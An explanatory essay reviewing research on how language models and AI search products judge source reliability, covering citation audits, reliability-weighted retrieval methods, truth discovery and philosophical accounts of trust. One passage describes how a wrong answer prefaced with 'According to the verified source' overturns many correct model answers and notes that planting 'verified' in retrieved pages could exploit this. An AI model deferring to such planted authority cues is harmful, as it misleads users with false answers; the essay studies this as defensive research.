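The models in the SMeL Test date from 2025 or earlier. The closest follow-up, *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 models, including GPT-5, in nearly 670,000 trials. The researchers asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a certain news site gave a figure, and asked again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 sites were real, and their reliability scores came from the merged ratings that Lin and colleagues published in 2023.

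A model that took reliability into account would change its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. For pairs of sites making the same claim, the models did this 51% or 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change was only 0.03. For popularity it was 0.07, which is still tiny.

Larger and newer models were better at judging whether a claim was likely to be true. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when a site contradicted them, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5. But larger and newer models were no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones.

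Part of the problem is that the models don't rate the sites very accurately. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate each site before answering, the models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published ones. The models' answers also only partly followed their own ratings, which correlated at 0.46 with the change in the answers.

In this experiment, somebody only tells the model what a site said, so it would be reasonable to give such hearsay little weight. To test whether this framing mattered, the researchers presented the claim to two small models, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, as a verified web search result or a retrieved passage, and got similar results.

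An unnamed source can have a much larger effect if it sounds official. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions with the note "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. In seven of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that were correct without it. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made no more mistakes with the note than without it.

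The note didn't name its source or say who had verified it. In the five open-weight models, a hesitant version of the note overturned the fewest answers and the "verified" version the most, although every version gave the same wrong answer. Anyone who can put the word "verified" into a retrieved page might be able to exploit this.

Developers already train models not to give in to users who insist on a wrong answer, but a model trained this way could still defer to anything that looks like a source. Kumar and Chopra compared the models' internal activity with and without each kind of note to find one pattern associated with claims from a source and another associated with claims from a user. They then removed one pattern at a time. In Qwen3.5 27B, removing the source pattern lowered agreement with a wrong source by about 70 percentage points, while removing the user pattern lowered it by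 only 11. Two other models gave similar results.

These findings are compatible with those of Ashkinaze and colleagues, because a model can be strongly influenced by the idea of a source while barely distinguishing one real news site from another.

### What AI search products cite

Commercial AI search products combine a model with a search engine, so what they cite depends on both. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analyzed 366,087 citations from 24,069 real conversations between March and May 2025. About 9% of the citations were to news outlets.

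| News citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| To higher-quality outlets | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| To left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| To right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| To the 20 most-cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |

The quality figures are less reassuring than they look because the standard is lenient. Yang used the same merged ratings as Ashkinaze's team and counted any outlet above 0.5 as high quality, on a scale where the Guardian gets 0.75. About a fifth of the news citations went to outlets with no rating. The figures also exclude the other 91% of citations, including the 10% that went to social media, where reliability is harder to judge.

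The political labels reflect who shared each outlet's articles on Twitter. Most of the remaining citations went to outlets in the center, such as Reuters, which alone received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also found a strong liberal lean in the sources that search-enabled models cited when checking political claims.

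Some of this lean could be a side effect of preferring highly rated outlets. Several large right-leaning outlets, such as Fox News, have middling or low ratings, so a system that followed the ratings would cite fewer of them even if politics played no part. The raters may also be biased, and the audits can't separate these explanations.

Competition for users is unlikely to change what the products cite. In 1,534 comparisons where people chose between two answers that both cited news, Yang found no significant link between their choice and the outlets' quality or politics. People tended to prefer the longer answer.

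*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search products with Google and Bing, using 55,936 queries from July and August 2025. The AI products cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 links on a page of ordinary search results. Overall, the AI products' sources were no more credible than the search engines', according to Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings.

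Gemini had the lowest credibility score, which Zhang and colleagues link to its reliance on Wikipedia for 41% of its citations. Media Bias/Fact Check rates Wikipedia at −0.9 on a scale from −10 to 10. Bing had the highest score, largely because 28% of the sites it cited were bing.com, which is rated 6.3. Whether Gemini's sources were really less accurate than Bing's depends almost entirely on whether Wikipedia deserves its rating.

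When an AI product and a search engine returned the same website, that website was most often the search engine's top result. This suggests that part of what looks like a model's preference comes from the search ranking.

The 2026 audits summarized in *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) focus more on how much the products differ. One found little overlap between the sources used by Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini, although Google owns all three. Another ran 712 real queries through ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found that they cited some domains repeatedly and many others rarely. The paper also cautions that the displayed citations are an incomplete record of what a system retrieved.

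Citation shares can change quickly. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (August 2026) reported that Reddit's share had dropped within days, according to the tracking company Promptwatch. Reddit's governance presumably didn't change in that time. A change in how ChatGPT searches or selects pages seems a more likely cause than a change in what the model had learned about Reddit. The quality shares from 2025 may therefore be well out of date.

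### How often AI products cite Grokipedia

The best available count of Grokipedia citations comes from Ahrefs, which sells data on web traffic and AI citations. In *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, Law (2026) reported in March that Wikipedia had 5 times as many pages as Grokipedia, 70 times as many AI citations and 1,615 times as much traffic.

By these figures, AI products cite an average Wikipedia page about 14 times as often as an average Grokipedia page. But relative to its traffic, Grokipedia gets about 23 times as many citations as Wikipedia, so popularity with human readers evidently doesn't fully explain which sites AI products cite. They may cite Grokipedia because it has long articles on subjects that few other sites cover.

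Reporters' tests fit that explanation. According to Dataconomy's summary of a Guardian investigation, GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions. The citations covered obscure topics, including claims about the historian Richard Evans that the Guardian had already debunked. ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia on subjects where the site's errors were well known, such as the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Gizmodo also got ChatGPT to cite Grokipedia by asking similar questions.

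According to Storyboard18, Google's AI Overviews usually list Grokipedia as one source among several, while ChatGPT sometimes puts it among the first. The risk is greatest on obscure topics, where there may be no better page to contradict it. When models in the SMeL Test had no better source to contradict a bad one, they almost always repeated the bad one.

### Governance, fame or familiarity?

The models in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues preferred institutions without knowing anything about their governance. Agencies and newspapers usually have editors or official procedures and social media users don't, but the newspapers in the experiment were invented and had no owners, editors or corrections policies. The models had only a name like "The Melvidra Herald" to go on, so they were responding to the kind of source it appeared to be. They would presumably have treated a newspaper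 with a corrupt owner the same way.

There is better evidence that models favor well-known sources, though a source's fame is a poor guide to who can correct it. All 13 models preferred the invented newspapers that had a higher circulation, and popularity had about twice the effect of reliability among the real sites that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested.

Familiarity alone explains less. Khan and colleagues searched ten collections of training text for documents that mentioned both an outlet and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared in many but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in few and ranked high. This rules out only an explanation based on the number of documents, because what is written about an outlet surely matters too.

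Training after pretraining also affects which sources a model prefers. Two models built from the same pretrained Llama model, one by Meta and one by DeepSeek, had markedly different preferences. Developers may therefore be able to change a model's preferences without changing its pretraining data.

*The SMeL Test* allows a rough comparison of kinds of governance, because its good sources were Britannica, the New York Times and Wikipedia. When Reddit contradicted them, GPT-4o failed to give the good source's answer 28%, 34% and 26% of the time, respectively. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 8%, 13% and 29% of the time. GPT-4o did slightly better with volunteer-run Wikipedia than with the Times, while Gemini did much worse. Writing style also differed between the sources, so these differences may have little to do with who runs each one.

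A cleaner test would use two invented newspapers with the same circulation and tell the model that one has an independent corrections desk while the other's owner approves every story. If those descriptions didn't change the model's answers, governance would have no influence of its own, even when the model had been told about it.

Models can use a source's track record when they are given one. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, told six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about two villagers who forecast a river's level. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six models rated a new forecast as 15.5 to 41.1 points more likely, on a 100-point scale, when it came from the better forecaster. Five also believed the better forecaster more about the hidden natural causes of events such as a fever, although being good at predicting rivers is weak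 evidence of knowing about fevers.

Guan gave the models the complete record in the prompt, with every forecast next to its outcome. A retrieved web page comes with no such record, so the model has to rely on the publisher's name and what it learned about that name in training.

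## Does ranking retrieved documents by reliability improve the answers?

A developer can make up for the missing record by giving each source a reliability prior. The search component can use the prior to choose which documents reach the model. The developer can also print it beside each document in the prompt, or use it inside the model to reduce the influence of low-scoring documents on the answer.

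### Multiplying relevance by reliability

The simplest method is to multiply the prior by the document's similarity score, which measures how closely its content matches the question:

score = similarity × prior

Suppose a blog post has a similarity of 0.82 and a government health page has 0.70. On similarity alone, the blog post ranks first. With a prior of 0.5 for blogs and 0.9 for government pages, the blog post scores 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41 and the government page scores 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the government page now ranks first.

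Those two priors come from Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, who set them by hand.

| Type of source | Prior |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Report by an organization | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

This is about as close as retrieval research has come to weighting sources by governance. It still isn't very close, because it gives every government source 0.90, whether that source is an independent statistics office or a propaganda department.

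A test of the formula used 120 health documents, 10 of which made false or misleading medical claims and were labeled "AI-generated" or "user-generated". For each of ten questions, a program found the 15 most similar documents, multiplied the scores and kept the top five. The share of those five on the right topic rose from 0.48 to 0.72.

This apparently large improvement is in the documents' relevance, not their truth. A source's type doesn't indicate a document's topic, so the relevant documents in this collection must have come more often from the highly rated types, which might not be the case in another collection.

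The reranking hardly changed the number of false documents, which took 16 of the 50 available places before it and 14 after. Four questions got fewer false documents, four got the same number and two got more, and every question still had at least one in its top five. This was also an easy test, because all the false documents had low-rated labels. When the researchers gave false documents better labels, the formula was less effective at keeping them out.

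The paper acknowledges that its results are exploratory because it tested only ten questions. The study also evaluated only the list of documents and didn't test whether a model's answers would have improved.

A more basic limit is that reranking only changes the order of the retrieved documents. If the only page on an obscure subject is false, it still ranks first, however low its reliability prior is. Models are also most likely to repeat a bad source when nothing contradicts it. To handle this case, a developer would need to set a minimum score below which the system reports that it found nothing reliable.

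Li and Chen (2026) tested the answers themselves in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their system starts with users' verdicts on a few documents and spreads them to others. A document's trust score rises if it shares a source with trusted documents or agrees with them, and falls if it contradicts them. The system adds a share of the trust score to the similarity score used in search, and also includes the trust score in the prompt. It gave more correct answers than the methods Li and Chen compared it with.

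The set-up helped the method, though. Two of the three question sets had no information about sources, so Li and Chen invented source groups, putting the true documents in some and the false documents in others. A single complaint about a false document could therefore lower the trust score of a group that contained only false documents. A real newspaper publishes both accurate and inaccurate articles, so a complaint about one article is much weaker evidence about the next.

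### Labels in the prompt

A developer can show the model every retrieved document and say how far to trust each one, rather than hiding the weak ones. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) call this credibility-aware generation in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*. They put a label of "high", "medium" or "low" credibility before each document. Ordinary models made limited use of these labels, so the researchers also trained some models on examples whose explanations referred to them.

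One of their tests used 480 multiple-choice questions about the news. For each question, the models got real reporting mixed with fake articles that language models had written to support a wrong option. These are the shares of correct answers when three-quarters of the articles were fake.

| Model | No labels | Labels | Labels and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9% | 21.3% | 44.2% |
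| Llama 2 13B | 20.4% | 22.7% | 48.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4% | 31.5% | 61.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 23.1% | 40.8% | not trained |

Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. When given the fake articles without labels, all four models scored slightly below that. Labels alone improved ChatGPT's score substantially but the Llama models' scores very little.

Training made a much bigger difference. It raised Llama 2 7B's score from 17.9% to 44.2%. But a copy trained on the same material without labels or explanations scored 32.9%, so more than half of the gain probably came from practice at answering questions from documents.

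The labels were also more accurate than any a developer could expect to have. Pan and colleagues had commissioned the fake articles, so they knew which ones they were and rated them all as low-reliability sources. A model could therefore discount every fake by following the labels.

Another of their experiments suggests how much the quality of the labels can matter, though it used general-knowledge questions and its labels measured relevance, not reliability. On MuSiQue, a difficult question set, the trained Llama 2 7B answered 34.0% of the questions correctly when the labels came from a search program and 62.6% when they came from a list of the passages that supported the answer. With the same model and documents, the average gain over three question sets was 14.4 points.

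Pan and colleagues argue for labeling doubtful documents instead of deleting them, since the labels may be wrong. In the news test, ChatGPT scored 40.8% with labels and 29.1% when the system discarded low-credibility documents. Discarding probably did worse because a document's label also depended on its relevance, so the system could throw out not only fake news but also real articles that were a poor match.

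### Turning down the model's attention

*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies credibility scores inside the model. A language model's attention heads control how much each earlier token influences the next one. CrAM multiplies the attention a head gives a document by the document's credibility score. It does this only in some heads, which the researchers chose by how much each one contributed to wrong answers on 100 practice questions.

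They first rescale the scores for each question:

adjusted score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The lowest-scoring document therefore always gets zero. If three documents score 8, 9 and 10 out of 10, their adjusted scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. The document that scored 8 loses all its influence in the chosen heads, although its original score was good.

The main experiment gave a model four passages from Wikipedia and one false news-style article written by GPT-3.5. In one version, Deng and colleagues gave each Wikipedia passage a score of 10 and each false article a score of 1. In the other, GPT-3.5 scored the documents itself. These are the shares of exactly correct answers from Llama 3 8B on 1,000 questions from each set.

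| What the model worked from | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 20.6% | 55.7% |
| Four Wikipedia passages | 33.1% | 64.3% |
| The four passages and a false article | 16.0% | 36.8% |
| The same, perfect scores in the prompt | 29.9% | 53.5% |
| The same, perfect scores, reduced attention | 36.9% | 64.4% |
| The same, GPT-3.5's scores in the prompt | 24.2% | 49.5% |
| The same, GPT-3.5's low scorers removed | 26.6% | 57.7% |
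| The same, GPT-3.5's scores, reduced attention | 30.7% | 62.2% |

When one of the five documents was a false article, the model gave worse answers than it did with no documents at all. Handling bad documents well can therefore improve answers a lot, and CrAM recovered most or all of the loss.

It is less clear that changing the attention is necessary. The researchers didn't test removing documents based on perfect scores, but that would leave only the four Wikipedia passages. Those passages alone gave 64.3% on TriviaQA, practically the same as CrAM's 64.4%. CrAM did better than the four passages on Natural Questions, perhaps because some of the false articles revealed the right answer by denying it. One might say, for example, that the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics "was not Roentgen, but Einstein".

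With GPT-3.5's scores, which did not come from the answers, CrAM beat simple removal by 1.4 to 4.5 points across three models and both question sets. Putting the scores in the prompt was unreliable. On TriviaQA, it lowered Llama 2 13B's accuracy from 28.0% to 23.1% even when the scores were perfect.

### Asking a model which source is better

*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses a language model to score documents. When retrieved documents disagree about a fact, the system uses GPT-4o-mini to rate each one for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others, then combines the ratings to choose between them.

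On 200 factual conflicts that people had already judged, the system chose the right document 82.7% of the time. GPT-4o-mini got 78.3% when it was just asked to choose, and random choice got 53.4%. The more elaborate method beat just asking by about nine cases, a difference that could partly be luck.

Authority had the most weight of the five criteria, at 0.31, because the formula gives the most weight to whichever criterion varies most between the documents. The high weight therefore isn't evidence that authoritative sources are more often right. If GPT-4o-mini's authority scores were widely spread but wrong, authority would still get a high weight.

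The whole system correctly answered 68.9% of the questions in ConflictQA, which is built around conflicting evidence, compared with 49.2% for ordinary retrieval. Some of that gain came from detecting conflicts and treating outdated documents differently from false ones. The result is still among the better evidence that judging sources can improve answers, because the credibility scores didn't depend on knowing which document was right.

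### Learning reliability from agreement

The main rival to rating sources in advance is to work out their reliability from what they say. This approach, called truth discovery, is older than chatbots. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, used it at Google to estimate the accuracy of websites. In simplified form, the method works like this:

1. Assume that every source is right 80% of the time.
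2. For each fact, use the sources' accuracy to calculate how likely each reported value is to be correct.
3. Reset each source's accuracy to the average probability of the facts it states.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

A site that often agrees with sites rated as accurate gets a higher accuracy rating itself, which gives its other claims more weight. The rating can be calculated without knowing who owns the site.

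Dong and colleagues also had to allow for programs that misread pages. In one example, four pages say that Barack Obama's nationality is American and two say Kenyan. Five extraction programs of varying quality produce 12 readings of each nationality, so counting the readings gives a tie. Their model compares the programs with one another, so it can attribute many of the "Kenyan" readings to bad programs rather than to errors on the websites.

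The researchers applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored about 119 million pages. To check the results, they sampled 100 websites with scores above 0.9 and examined ten facts from each. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy, and most of the others failed because their facts were trivial, such as a Hindi film site stating that its films are in Hindi. All 15 gossip sites they examined scored in the bottom half, though 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links.

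This is good evidence that the method can find accurate sites, at least for facts that fit into a database. But it needs enough facts, and the programs extracted only one each from more than a billion pages. Dong and colleagues also did not test whether the scores would improve answers.

Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, use agreement among the documents retrieved for a single question. A program measures how far apart the documents are in meaning. The method imagines a perfectly true document and estimates how far each real one is from it. For documents 1, 2 and 3:

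distance of 1 from the truth = ½ × (distance 1–2 + distance 1–3 − distance 2–3)

Suppose the squared distance between documents 1 and 2 is 0.2, and the squared distance from document 3 to each of them is 0.6. The squared distance from the truth is then ½ × (0.2 + 0.6 − 0.6) = 0.1 for documents 1 and 2, and ½ × (0.6 + 0.6 − 0.2) = 0.5 for document 3. Credibility is one divided by this result, so the scores are 10, 10 and 2.

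The formula assumes that the documents' errors are independent. If documents 1 and 2 were exact copies, the distance between them would be zero, and the formula would give both infinite credibility. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable, but they think this is rare in practice.

With the scores in the prompt, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose on all four sets of short questions, by between 1.8 and 7 points. Gemma 7B's results ranged from a gain of about 31 points on one set to a loss of 4 on another. This version of the method also runs the model several times and picks the most typical answer, so some of the gains may come from the repeated attempts. The documents mostly differed in whether they contained the answer, so the main results concern relevance more than the honesty of sources.

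Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, combine the two approaches. They estimate each source's reliability from earlier questions, then use those estimates to weight the sources' votes on new ones. In one example, two sources say that a television series returned in November 2018, and a third gives the correct date, November 2017. A simple majority vote picks 2018, but the two sources for that date have estimated reliabilities of only 0.26 and 0.32, against 0.89 for the third, so the weighted vote picks 2017.

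A tougher test used nine artificial sources, each right either 90% or 10% of the time. Simple majority voting became much less accurate once more than four were unreliable, while the weighted vote was more robust.

They also estimated the reliability of three real sources, two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news, by having GPT-4o-mini check the sources' claims against Google News. The estimates were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, close to the shares of claims that fact-checks found true, which were 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74. But the politicians' claims came from PolitiFact, and the news results may have included the fact-checks themselves. A little-known site whose claims nobody has examined would be much harder to score.

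### When three sources count as one

All these methods depend on whether the sources that agree reached their conclusions independently. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false before anyone checks it. One source that is right 90% of the time says it is true, and three others that are each right 70% of the time say it is false.

The sources can be combined by converting each one's accuracy p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). A source that is right 90% of the time has log-odds of 2.20, and one that is right 70% of the time has 0.85. If the sources make their mistakes independently, the log-odds on each side add. The three weaker sources total 2.54 (added before rounding), which is more than the stronger source's 2.20. The difference of 0.34 converts back to a probability of about 58% that the three weaker sources are right.

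Now suppose that all three printed the same press release. They provide one piece of evidence, worth 0.85, and the better source wins easily.

| Relationship between the three sources | Their combined log-odds | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 2.54 | about 58% |
| Two of them share an origin | 1.69 | 38% |
| All three share an origin | 0.85 | 21% |

Getting from 58% to 21% by changing the ratings instead would require raising the better source's accuracy from 90% to 98%. Few rating systems could justify such a fine distinction, so identifying which sources copied from others may help more than ranking them precisely.

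Copying matters even more when there are many possible wrong answers, as with a date. Independent sources seldom make the same mistake, so their agreement is strong evidence. In Dong and colleagues' model, with ten equally likely wrong values, three independent sources that agree on a date would have a 99% chance of being right when the better source disagrees with them. If they had copied one another, the chance would be 19%.

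Dong and colleagues' basic formula assumes that sources are independent, and they wrote that detecting copies across billions of web sources was still an open problem. Deleting identical text doesn't catch a rewritten press release, and models don't correct for such copies, since they tend to favor the claim that appears more often.

Information about governance could help developers avoid counting the same report many times. If a government sends the same script to hundreds of newspapers, a developer who knows that it controls them can count their articles as one source, even if nobody has measured how accurate the newspapers are. Common ownership suggests but doesn't prove that articles share a source, because two papers in one group may still send their own reporters.

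### How often are the documents right?

The example began with even odds, but a real system seldom has such a neutral starting point. It also has the model's own knowledge, which may contradict everything it retrieved. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, treat this as a choice between two sources, the documents and the model's memory. Their formula has the same form as the one above:

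log-odds that the documents are right = prior + evidence

The prior depends on how often retrieved documents are correct where the system is used, so a hospital's own library and the open web would need different priors.

To test this, Pham and Tran changed only the information supplied with each question. They scored systems by the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with nothing added or deducted for declining to answer. With one recent model, Qwen3.5, methods that followed the supplied information scored 64 to 72 when it was right and −57 to −74 when it was wrong. Some methods that relied on the model's memory avoided the large losses when the information was wrong but gained much less when it was right.

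A fixed rule's average score therefore depends on the share of documents that are right. A method that scores 65 with right documents and −60 with wrong ones would average 52.5 if 90% of the documents were right, but only 2.5 if half were. No single setting is best everywhere, so one published table of priors would not be best for all uses.

Pham and Tran's system, which adjusts how much it relies on the documents, beat the best existing method at every mixture of correct and incorrect documents they tried, by up to 26 points. But they gave it the true share of correct documents each time. A developer would have to estimate that share, and the estimate would go out of date if someone flooded the web with false pages.

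### When the only correct page has a low rating

Suppose a patient asks whether a drug works. Five government and journal pages describe a successful trial, but a specialist's blog post reports that the journal has since retracted the trial's paper. The blog post matches the question best, with a similarity of 0.95, while the other pages each have 0.60. If the system multiplies similarity by a reliability prior of 0.5 for the blog and 0.9 for the other pages, the blog post scores 0.475 and the others 0.54. A system that passes only the top five documents to the model would leave out the blog post, and with it the news of the retraction. The blog post would be left out even if it matched the question perfectly, because it would score only 0.50.

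The other methods do little better. With reliability labels in the prompt, the model still sees the blog post, but it is marked "low" alongside five pages marked "high". CrAM would give the post no attention in the chosen heads, and a method based on agreement would rate it lower because it disagrees with the other pages. The five pages should count as a single source because they all depend on one trial, but that source would still have a far higher rating than the blog.

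This may not be unusual. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy websites that Dong and colleagues identified had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A low PageRank is different from a bad rating, but raters are least likely to have assessed little-known sites. In Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's table, an unknown source scores 0.35, lower than a blog.

A strong preference for reliable sources can also leave a system without the answer. In a test by Hwang and colleagues with 1,000 artificial sources, accuracy was 68.9% when they consulted the four most reliable sources, and 76.8% when they consulted the four most reliable among those that had relevant information.

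For the patient's question, the best solution is to check the claim. The blog post probably links to the retraction notice, and a system that opened the link could confirm the retraction without trusting the blog. But the system can only do this if the post ranks high enough to be included. A developer could reserve one of the five places for the document most similar to the question, regardless of its rating, although a false page would get that place if it were the closest match.

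## Who would set the weights, and what are the strongest objections?

Somebody has to choose the weights, such as a reliability prior of 0.5 for a blog. In the retrieval experiments, researchers set these numbers by hand or had another model produce them. In commercial products, the developers decide, and they have published very little about how.

### What developers tell their models about sources

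Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites" during a task, but the passage doesn't explain how to recognize such websites. Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence, even when that is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". A fixed bonus for every government website would be hard to reconcile with this aim.

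OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) directs its models to "evidence-based information from reliable sources" on factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. On contested questions, they should describe the significant views, "particularly those supported by reliable sources". Neither passage defines "reliable".

Developers also write a system prompt, instructions that the model gets before each conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026) has rules about political even-handedness but none about which newspapers or journals to believe. It does name three websites, including a wiki written by volunteers, where Claude can send people for safety information about illegal drugs, but Anthropic doesn't explain the choice.

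There may be other instructions that outsiders can't see. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that Anthropic publishes the prompts for its consumer apps but not for its Claude Code or Cowork products. A year earlier, some of the instructions for Claude's tools became public only through a leak.

The best clue to how Grokipedia weights sources is a table that McGrady got by asking Grok how it ranks them. Depending on the subject, the table ranked posts by verified X users and government documents as high as peer-reviewed papers or higher. It listed the Kremlin's website as an example of a high-priority source on historical events. McGrady warns that Grok may not describe its own workings accurately, but thinks the table at least shows how xAI wants the site to look.

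A model instructed to prefer "reliable" sources, without a definition of "reliable", will judge them by whatever preferences it picked up in training. Nobody chose those preferences deliberately, and they follow popularity slightly more than reliability.

### How can an outsider choose between experts?

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers a similar problem, in which a layperson hears two experts disagree about something she can't judge herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she could use, and each has a rough equivalent for a language model.

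| Goldman's evidence | Rough equivalent for a model |
|---|---|
| The arguments each expert gives, and how well they answer each other | The text of the page |
| How many other experts agree | Agreement between documents |
| What other people who can judge expertise think, including those who award credentials | Reliability ratings |
| The experts' interests and biases | Who owns, funds and can overrule the source |
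| The experts' past record | Checked accuracy |

Laypeople usually can't follow the arguments well enough to judge them, so they have to rely on indirect signs, such as who has a quick answer to every objection. Quick answers may only show who is better at debating. Quality classifiers have much the same weakness, since they reward pages that read well.

Counting experts can mislead her too. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers repeat whatever he says. A follower would agree with the guru with probability 1 whether the claim were true or false. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence. This reasoning also applies to newspapers that print the same press release.

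Goldman thinks experts' past records may be a layperson's best evidence of whom to trust. A layperson can't check an astronomer's calculations, but if the astronomer predicts an eclipse, she can see whether it happens.

Governance belongs mostly under interests and biases, but it can also help in assessing a source's past record. A newspaper that publishes dated corrections creates a public record of its own mistakes.

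Helen Longino, another philosopher, focuses more on communities than on individual experts. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she argues that a community's beliefs deserve to count as knowledge only if criticism can really change them, and she gives four conditions for this. The right-hand column adds examples, not taken from Longino, of what an outsider could check.

| Longino's condition | What an outsider could check |
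|---|---|
| There are recognized places for criticism | Whether there is a public talk page, letters column or complaints desk |
| The community responds to criticism and sometimes changes its views | How many complaints lead to a change, and how quickly |
| There are public standards that critics can appeal to | Whether the source publishes its rules on evidence and corrections |
| Argument settles disagreements, not status or power | Who gets blocked or overruled, and by whom |

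Grokipedia still had a form for criticism during its five-month halt, but nobody acted on what readers sent in. The Croatian Wikipedia had talk pages and published standards, but its administrators blocked the people who used them. Longino meant her four conditions to explain when beliefs are justified, not to predict error rates, so a source that meets all four could still be wrong more often than one that doesn't.

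Information about a source's editorial governance is most useful when there is no other evidence about a claim. Suppose one newspaper reports this morning that a minister has resigned, and no other outlet has a report to compare it with. No fact-checker has looked at it yet, and the prose would read the same if the story were false. But a reader could already know whether the paper requires a second source, whether it corrects its mistakes, and whether the minister's rivals own it.

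Governance is also harder to fake than style, at least in part. A language model can make a tea review look encyclopedic in seconds, but a newspaper needs years to build up a record of corrections or of stories that embarrassed its owner. A source can, however, write a page describing a corrections policy in an afternoon. The case for using governance is therefore much stronger when it rests on records of what a source has done than on what the source promises to do.

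### A good process can still publish falsehoods

Well-run journals and newspapers publish some false claims, and extra weight gives those claims more influence. One reply is that a reliability prior is only a starting point, which strong evidence can outweigh. If a journal's claims are right 95% of the time, the odds that a given claim is true start at 19 to 1. Suppose the model then finds a notice that would be 50 times more likely to exist if the claim were false. The odds become 19 to 50, which is about a 28% chance that the claim is true.

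This reply works for retrieval if the notice reaches the model, but fails if the system has already used the prior to discard the page carrying the notice. It is even weaker for pretraining, which has no step where the model compares a paper with its retraction.

A harder problem is that somebody can take over an institution and leave its rules in place. A developer could look at practice instead of rules, for example by tracking appointments, blocks and how long complaints take to resolve, and could let every weight expire unless somebody renews it. Both would help, though doing this for thousands of sources would be expensive.

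Weighting could also make capture more common. The Croatian edition was apparently worth capturing because it had readers. If AI developers gave a respected newspaper five times the influence of an ordinary website, whoever bought the newspaper would get that influence too, and would have good reason to leave its corrections page unchanged to keep the higher weight.

### Do the people who rate sources lean left?

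Sanger thinks Wikipedia has a "GASP" bias, short for globalist, academic, secular and progressive. He complains that its editors keep out "most ordinary conservative media outlets", even as sources for what conservatives believe. DiResta summarizes him as saying that editors accept CNN and The Washington Post but avoid The Federalist and The Epoch Times because of partisanship. Sanger wants to abolish what he calls source blacklists and allow competing articles that declare their viewpoints. He also says that 85% of Wikipedia's most powerful editors are anonymous. In Goldman's terms, anonymity hides the editors' interests from the people deciding whether to trust them.

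Sanger had ChatGPT 4o rate the introductions of 11 articles from 1 (neutral) to 5 (biased). Wikipedia averaged 3.5 and Grokipedia 2.1. He had originally picked the topics to illustrate Wikipedia's bias, and he says the test is not a scientific study.

For weighting sources, the definition of bias matters more than the sample. Sanger told the model to count an article as biased if it took a definite position on a question the public widely disputes. Wikipedia's introduction on alternative medicine got a 5, partly for stating that the treatments "lack biological plausibility". That statement counts against the article whether or not it is true, so a source could score as more neutral while becoming less accurate.

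DiResta answers that Wikipedia's rules are written down, that its editors argue in public, and that anyone with good evidence can join in. She thinks people attack the sourcing rules because credible outlets have already discredited what they want to say. McGrady adds that ideology itself isn't a criterion in the rules. He thinks the list of rated sources contains many right-wing outlets because people try to cite unreliable right-wing outlets more often. But he accepts that the list has led editors to classify sources that need some nuance, and so to cut short arguments they should have case by case.

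DiResta's answer defends the procedure well, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are right. A community whose members mostly share one outlook can follow open rules and still judge the other side's newspapers too harshly. Longino thinks a community needs critics who don't share its assumptions, which gives Sanger some support. But she also expects critics to respond to evidence, so her account doesn't support giving every critic a permanent place.

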